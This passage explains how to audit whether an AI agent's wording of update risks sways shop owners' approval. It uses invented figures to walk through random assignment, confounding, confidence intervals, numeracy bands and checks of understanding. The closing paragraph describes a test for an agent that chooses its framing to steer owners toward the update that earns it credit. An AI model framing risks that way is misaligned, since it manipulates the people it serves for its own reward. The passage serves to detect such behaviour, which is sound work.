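With such a log, a developer can measure how much the wording affects approval. Suppose that 1,000 owners face the shop's choice. Half read that the quick update is "97% safe" and the slow one "99% safe". The other half read that "3 in 100 lose a day's orders" with the quick update and 1 in 100 with the slow one. Both groups also read that the slow update closes the shop for four hours. All the figures in this audit are invented:

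| | "97% safe" | "3 in 100 lose a day's orders" |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 500 | 500 |
| Approve the quick update | 400 (80%) | 300 (60%) |

The risk is the same in both groups, so a gap of 20 points looks like the effect of the wording. That conclusion is safe only if the auditor decided at random who read which version. Suppose instead that the agent chose, and that the wording made no difference at all. Easygoing owners approve 90% of the time and cautious ones 50%, whatever they read. If the agent said "97% safe" mostly to easygoing owners, the result would be identical:

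- "97% safe", shown to 75% easygoing and 25% cautious owners: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%
- "3 in 100", shown to 25% easygoing and 75% cautious owners: 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%

Random assignment rules this out by making the two groups alike on average, in caution and in everything else, which leaves chance as the only other explanation for the difference. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500) = 2.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 26 points and the wording clearly matters. With 50 owners in each group, the interval would run from about 2 to 38 points.

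The auditor can't tell which part of the wording matters, because the versions differ in whether they are positive or negative, whether they use a percentage or a count, and whether they name the loss. To separate these effects, the auditor would need more versions, such as "97 in 100 lose nothing" and "3% lose a day's orders".

The auditor should also compare the versions within bands of numeracy, using scores from owners who agreed to take a test beforehand. If the two bands are the same size, the 20 points might break down like this:

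| Numeracy band | "97% safe" | "3 in 100" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 88% | 56% | 32 points |
| Upper half | 72% | 64% | 8 points |
| Everyone | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

Here the wording sways less numerate owners four times as much as more numerate ones. The two effects differ by 24 points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 35. Judging by the experiments on framing, real differences between the bands would probably be much smaller and would take a larger sample to detect. An average effect of zero can also hide a problem if a wording raises approval in one band and lowers it in the other. The Japanese study of survival rates suggests this could happen.

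Errors in the test make this comparison less accurate. If a quarter of each band belonged in the other, the measured gap between the two effects would be half the true one. A small gap between bands is therefore weak evidence that an agent treats everyone alike.

Suppose the developer then rewrites the request until both versions get 60% approval. The wording no longer changes how many people approve, but that doesn't prove that they understand. Imagine 100 owners for each version, half of whom would approve if they understood the risk:

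| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the risk | 80 | 40 |
| Understand it and approve | 40 | 20 |
| Misread it and approve | 20 | 40 |
| Total approvals | 60 | 60 |
| Answers that understanding would have changed | 10 | 30 |

Version A has the same figures as the default table in the earlier example, where everyone who misreads the request approves. In Version B, 60 people misread it, and their answers are unrelated to what they want. Twenty of them approve but would have refused if they had understood the request, and 10 refuse but would have approved. An auditor who looked only at approval would call the two versions equally good.

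The audit therefore has to measure understanding too, by asking a random sample in each group to restate the risk before the agent acts. It should also use imaginary updates first, or let owners reconsider after a full explanation, since some will read a version that the developer already suspects is misleading.

A simpler audit doesn't involve any owners. The developer gives the agent the same two updates many times, changing only one thing at a time. Some runs vary whether the owner's past messages are fluent or clumsy, and others vary whether the agent earns credit when she picks the quick update or the slow one. If the agent writes "97% safe" when it gains from the quick update and "3 in 100" when it gains from the slow one, it is choosing its wording to steer her toward the update that earns it credit.
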